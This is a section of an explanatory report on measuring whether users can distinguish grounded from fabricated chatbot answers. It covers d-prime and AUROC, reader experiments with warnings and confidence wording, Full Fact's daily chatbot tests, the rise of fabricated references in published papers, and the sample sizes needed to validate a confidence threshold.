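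## Whether users can tell the difference, and how to show it

A confidence score, a flag or a citation reduces harm only if it changes which answers people accept. A builder can measure this by showing people a mix of grounded and fabricated answers and counting how many of each they accept.

To show whether users can tell correct answers from wrong ones, a study needs to measure how often they accept each kind. Workplace Insight (2024) describes a small survey in which programmers missed nearly 40% of ChatGPT's mistakes. They could tell the two apart fairly well if they accepted 95% of its correct answers, but did no better than chance if they accepted only 40%.

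### Measuring discernment

Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"). If *H* is the share of grounded answers that people accept and *F* is the share of fabricated ones, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. In the underlying model, each answer seems more or less credible to a reader, who accepts it if it seems credible enough. *d′* is the difference between the average perceived credibility of grounded and fabricated answers, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reader who can't tell them apart, however trusting or suspicious that reader is.

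Suppose readers accept 90% of grounded answers and 80% of fabricated ones. Their *d′* is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. The table compares them with readers who see a general warning that the system makes mistakes and readers who have a more useful aid. The lower rows apply the same rates to 1,000 answers, 200 of them fabricated.

| | No aid | Warning | Useful aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers accepted | 90% | 60% | 88% |
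| Fabricated answers accepted | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| *d′* | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.70 |
| Grounded answers accepted, of 800 | 720 | 480 | 704 |
| Fabricated answers accepted, of 200 | 160 | 90 | 60 |
| Fabricated share of accepted answers | 18% | 16% | 8% |

The warning makes readers more suspicious of all answers without helping them tell grounded from fabricated ones. It leads them to reject 70 fabrications but also 240 grounded answers. That may still be worthwhile if accepting a fabrication does more than 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a grounded answer, but a stricter threshold has the same kind of effect. The useful aid leads readers to reject 100 fabrications and only 16 grounded answers.

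With the warning, *d′* falls even though the gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 10 percentage points to 15, because *d′* gives a 10-point gap more weight near 90% than near 50%. Subtracting the rates would suggest that the warning had helped. This result depends on the bell-curve model, which may not fit real readers, so researchers should report both acceptance rates as well as *d′*.

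The fall from 0.44 to 0.38 is also too small to show that the warning made discernment worse. With 1,000 independent judgements of each kind in each group, the difference would have a margin of error of about ±0.18. Such a study could show little more than that the warning brought no large improvement.

Averaging acceptance rates across readers can distort *d′* too. Suppose one reader accepts 93% of grounded answers and 69% of fabricated ones, while another accepts 31% and 7%. Each has a *d′* of about 1, but their average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a *d′* of only about 0.6. A warning that makes only some readers more cautious could therefore lower the combined *d′* without making anyone worse at telling the answers apart. Researchers can avoid this by computing *d′* for each reader and then averaging. If a reader accepts all 20 grounded answers, *z* is infinite, so a common correction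 adds half an answer to the number accepted and one to the total, which gives 20.5/21, or 98%.

#### How much a score could help

The same model connects readers with the AUROC of a confidence score:

AUROC = Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier results and puts the AUROC of confidence scores at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That range corresponds to a *d′* of 0.74 to 1.47. The useful aid in the table, at 1.70, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89.

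Readers who have only a typical confidence score would therefore fall short of the useful aid, even if they used the score perfectly. To reach 1.70, they would also need something like a passage from the source or some knowledge of the subject. The AUROC figures are for predicting whether an answer is correct, so the range might differ for predicting whether it is supported.

### What experiments on readers have found

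*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compares readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Readers saw each answer with an explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is the corresponding difference in AUROC. Both are measured against labels that record whether the answers were correct.

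Readers overestimated how often the answers were right when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal scores contained information about likely errors that the wording did not convey.

In a second experiment, the explanations expressed different degrees of certainty. The researchers then used a rule to match the wording to the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although readers' calibration error generally stayed higher than the model's. For the discrimination gap, the Bayes factors were above 100 for two of the models and 6.48 for the third. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the improvement, and a value of 6.48 means that the data are about six times as likely if the wording makes a difference as if it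 makes none.

Steyvers and colleagues applied the rule to responses they had already collected and compared the result with their first experiment, so no reader in the comparison used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording, which could help or mislead them. If a model gave an invented dissertation title a high score, the rule would present it in confident language.

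#### Warnings

Warnings don't always cause the indiscriminate distrust shown in the table. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a study of 419 people, a warning improved detection of hallucinations without significantly changing how truthful genuine answers seemed. Participants rated genuine answers as the most truthful, followed by answers with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones.

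That is the pattern a builder wants, though the lack of a significant change doesn't prove that the warning did no harm. The study also shows why the difficulty of the test items matters. If most of them are major hallucinations, readers will look better at spotting errors than they would be with an answer that gets one date wrong.

#### Fluency

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. The equal ratings don't show whether users missed the errors or noticed them but forgave them because the answers were well written.

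The comparison changes both style and accuracy. To separate their effects, an experiment needs eloquent and curt answers, with right and wrong examples of each. If eloquence raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, it makes readers more trusting but leaves *d′* about the same. If it mainly raises acceptance of wrong answers, it makes readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Plainer wording would help in both cases, but a stricter threshold would make up for only the first.

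The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, gives two reasons why people follow incorrect advice from automated systems. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the report says people may overlook signs of an error, or they may think the system's judgement is better than their own. Highlighting a doubtful claim could help with the first problem, but it might do little for someone who notices the highlight and still defers to the system.

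#### Doubting, checking and using

An experiment can find that users doubt fabricated answers and still leave open whether they act on them. Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, review research on people who consult a chatbot for a practical purpose, such as health advice or shopping. They separate three outcomes that earlier studies often confuse:

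- *Skepticism* is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking.
- *Verification* is using another source to check it.
- *Reliance* is using the answer in a decision.

Suppose 100 people read the earlier answer that calling an ambulance in Japan costs money. Sixty doubt it. Of those, 25 look it up and drop it, 15 drop it without checking, and 20 use it anyway. The 40 who never doubted it also use it. Skepticism is 60%, verification is 25% and reliance is 60%. If a warning raised skepticism to 80% but the extra doubters all used the answer too, reliance would stay at 60%, and the warning would look successful only to someone measuring skepticism. A study that reports *d′* should specify whether "accepting" an answer means believing it or acting on it.

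A confidence score might help most by showing people which answers to check. In the calibration example, 120 of the 200 answers that scored 0.50 were fabrications, so a person who checked only those would find one in fewer than two checks on average. Among the 600 answers that scored 0.95, it would take about 20 checks to find each fabrication. People may well stop checking long before that and be misled by the fabrications they miss.

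#### Citations

Readers can open a cited source to check whether it supports a claim, but they may instead accept the claim because it has a citation, which tells them very little. An experiment can test for this by showing the same answers with no citation, a relevant one and an irrelevant one. If the irrelevant citation raises acceptance as much as the relevant one does, readers are responding to the presence of a citation.

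Such a test should include fabricated answers that cite real but irrelevant pages, because search systems often attach citations that don't support the claim. The researchers should also record which readers open the source, since a citation may help them but mislead the rest.

### Errors outside experiments

People who use chatbots for everyday questions have few cues for telling grounded answers from fabricated ones. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results, though the chatbots answered many questions reliably and did not repeat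 the main false claims around the most sensitive ones.

The errors included several that a reader would have struggled to spot. TRT Haber, a Turkish news site, lists examples from the five chatbots, which were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok:

- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Several models gave 2025 as the year England last won a major football trophy on some days and 2022 on others. The right answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.
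- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current weekly payment to asylum seekers, a rate that £9.95 had replaced in June 2025.
- On 4 August, Gemini stated that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026.

The last two errors need different checks. An old official page would support the £8.86, so a checker would pass it unless it also checked the page's date. For the boats, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Both inputs came from published figures, but Gemini calculated the answer itself and presented it as a statistic.

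Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, observed that the answers had the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date. The changing football answer would have been a useful warning to someone who asked on several days, but most people ask only once.

Exact details aren't a reliable cue either. In an earlier trial by Full Fact, Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT attributed the same video to an Israeli news outlet, named a street in Tel Aviv and gave a date in October 2024.

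Full Fact's test measures the chatbots rather than their readers, so it can't provide a *d′*. It also covers only 22 questions. Five chatbots answering the same 22 questions every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but repeated answers to one question are little evidence of how a chatbot would answer another. If a chatbot had answered all 22 correctly every time, its error rate on similar questions could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

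#### Fabricated references in published papers

Scientists, referees and editors should be better than most people at noticing invented references, yet these are reaching print more often. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues checked biomedical papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. They found that about one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

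The share of affected papers thus rose about tenfold. The letter's 12-fold increase is in the number of fabricated references, and some papers contained more than one. According to HealthDay, the audit covered 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references, checked 97.1 million of those references, and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

The published rates of fabricated references are more likely to be too low than too high. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the precision of the automatic checks at 91%, so about 9% of the flagged references may be real. But Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and many fabrications were probably among them. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only with an identifier that was made up or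 belonged to something else.

The audit also cannot show that a language model wrote each reference. The letter also mentions paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate misconduct. AI writing tools are a likely cause of much of the increase, because they are known to invent references and the rise coincides with their spread.

Topaz told ThePrint that publishers had left 98.4% of the flagged papers uncorrected. Other scientists can therefore copy the invented references in them, and a search for an invented title may now find it in a published reference list.

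Machine learning papers also contain fabricated references. GPTZero, the company behind the commercial checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or about one paper in 91. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Detector* that each of the 53 papers had passed three to five expert referees. The one-in-91 rate isn't comparable with the biomedical rate because the two teams used different methods.

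The referees may never have looked at the references, so missing the fakes doesn't show that experts can't recognise them. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, this could be a failure of skepticism or of verification, and the two need different remedies. Neralla and colleagues found that many fabricated titles closely resembled real ones, while the listed authors usually didn't match. Someone who finds a familiar-looking title should therefore compare the authors before accepting the reference.

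### Evidence needed before users rely on a score

A builder who tells users to trust answers above a certain score is making a claim about both the answers and the users. The builder needs five kinds of evidence to support that claim.

If the interface presents an answer as supported by sources, the test labels must record whether sources support it. If the labels recorded correctness instead, a correctly guessed birthday would count in the score's favour even though it was a guess. People should also check a sample of the labels, including some for grounded answers.

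Users will act on the answers above the confidence threshold, so the error rate among those answers matters more than AUROC or average calibration. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Under the bell-curve model, the share discarded is about 46% with an AUROC of 0.85, 70% with 0.79 and 96% with 0.70. A system with a strict error limit can therefore withhold almost all its valid answers even when its score has a respectable AUROC.

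An average across subjects can hide one in which the score fails, as it did for Saudi law in the legal citations example. The differences between subjects can also be unexpected. LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information, study says* describes a *BMJ Open* study that tested five chatbots with 50 medical questions. Experts judged half of the answers problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. A builder who tested only the subjects that seem most dangerous would have got too favourable a picture.

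Test questions should date from after the builder fitted the score and chose the threshold. A score fitted in June 2026 could have rated "Keir Starmer" a safe answer to a question about the UK prime minister, but by August that answer would have been wrong. Randomly splitting one old set of questions in half can't reveal this kind of error, because both halves are equally out of date.

The builder should run a user study that randomly assigns people to see the answers with or without the score, then measure which answers they accept and which they use. The answers must include confident fabrications, and the builder must report the results for those separately.

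#### How many answers to label

A builder can work out the smallest useful sample from the case in which it contains no fabrications. If the true rate of fabrication among accepted answers were *u*, a sample of *n* would contain none with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *u*, the builder needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *u*).

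Under the zero-error case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, an error limit of 5% requires 59 accepted answers with no errors, and a limit of 1% requires 299. A system that accepts 60% of questions would need about 98 questions to produce 59 accepted answers, and about 498 to produce 299.

These are minimum sample sizes, and a good system can still fail at them. A system with a true fabrication rate of 1% has a 45% chance of producing at least one fabrication in 59 answers, and one is enough to keep the test from establishing the 5% limit. A larger sample can establish that limit despite a few fabrications.

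| Fabrications allowed | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1% passes | Answers needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 773 |

The builder has to choose a row before seeing the labels. Someone who labels 59 answers, finds a fabrication and then labels 34 more has had two chances to pass, so they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

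Each subject needs its own sample. Suppose 299 accepted answers contain no fabrications, but only 25 of them concern the rare subject from the calibration example. The builder can claim a fabrication rate below 1% for the whole mixture of questions, but only below about 11% for the rare subject. Showing a rate below 5% for each of ten subjects takes at least 590 accepted answers, or 59 per subject, and the 95% confidence applies to each subject separately. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the builder would need 104 answers without a fabrication in each subject, or 1,040 in total.

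#### Confident fabrications in a user study

A good average can hide harm from the score itself. Suppose that 80% of fabrications have low scores and 20% have high ones. Without the score, readers accept 80% of both. With it, they accept only 15% of the low-scoring fabrications but 90% of the high-scoring ones. Overall they accept

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 90% = 30%,

the same as with the useful aid in the earlier table. If they also accept 88% of grounded answers, *d′* is 1.70 and the study looks like a clear success. But readers now accept confident fabrications slightly more often than grounded answers, and more often than they did before they had the score.

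A study needs about 200 independent judgements of confident fabrications in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so if each person judged five such answers, with a correlation of 0.2 between those judgements, the study would need about 360 judgements per group, from 72 people. It should also use many different fabrications, because 200 people judging the same invented title would mainly show how people judge that title.

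The proportion of fabricated answers also matters. People may be more alert in an experiment where half the answers are fabricated than when using a real system where one in 50 is. Researchers could include a group that sees fabrications at a realistic rate, but that group would have to judge many more answers to encounter enough fabricated ones.

#### Which studies meet which conditions

No study in the table meets all five conditions. "Later questions" means questions from after the score or threshold was fixed. The last column refers to a randomized test that included confident fabrications.

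| Study | Labels | Risk among confident answers | By subject | Later questions | User study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushdi and colleagues | Match with religious texts | Bounded on calibration data | One subject | No | No |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Support, checked by hand | Average guarantee, tested on small samples | By question set | No | No |
| Obeso and colleagues | Support, mostly judged by a model | Not bounded | By question set | No | No |
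| Alrajeh | Match with official legal texts | 91% of fabrications scored at least 0.8 | By law | No | No |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Correctness | Not bounded | By topic | Other question sets, not later ones | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Correctness | Not bounded | By question type | No | Readers, but with the wording rule applied afterwards |
| Nahar and colleagues | Genuine or hallucinated | No score | Not the aim | No | Tested a warning, not a score |
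| Full Fact | Judged by fact-checkers | No score | 22 questions | The same questions for ten weeks | No |

Few studies examine both thresholds and how readers use them. Rushdi and colleagues can bound how often their system mislabels a quotation, but nobody has tested whether people use its abstentions well. Steyvers and colleagues show that wording based on a model's confidence can help readers, but their labels don't record whether answers are supported, and they don't report separately on errors made with high confidence. A builder could study both questions by taking a system with a tested threshold and a set of labelled confident fabrications, and randomly assigning users to see the score or not.
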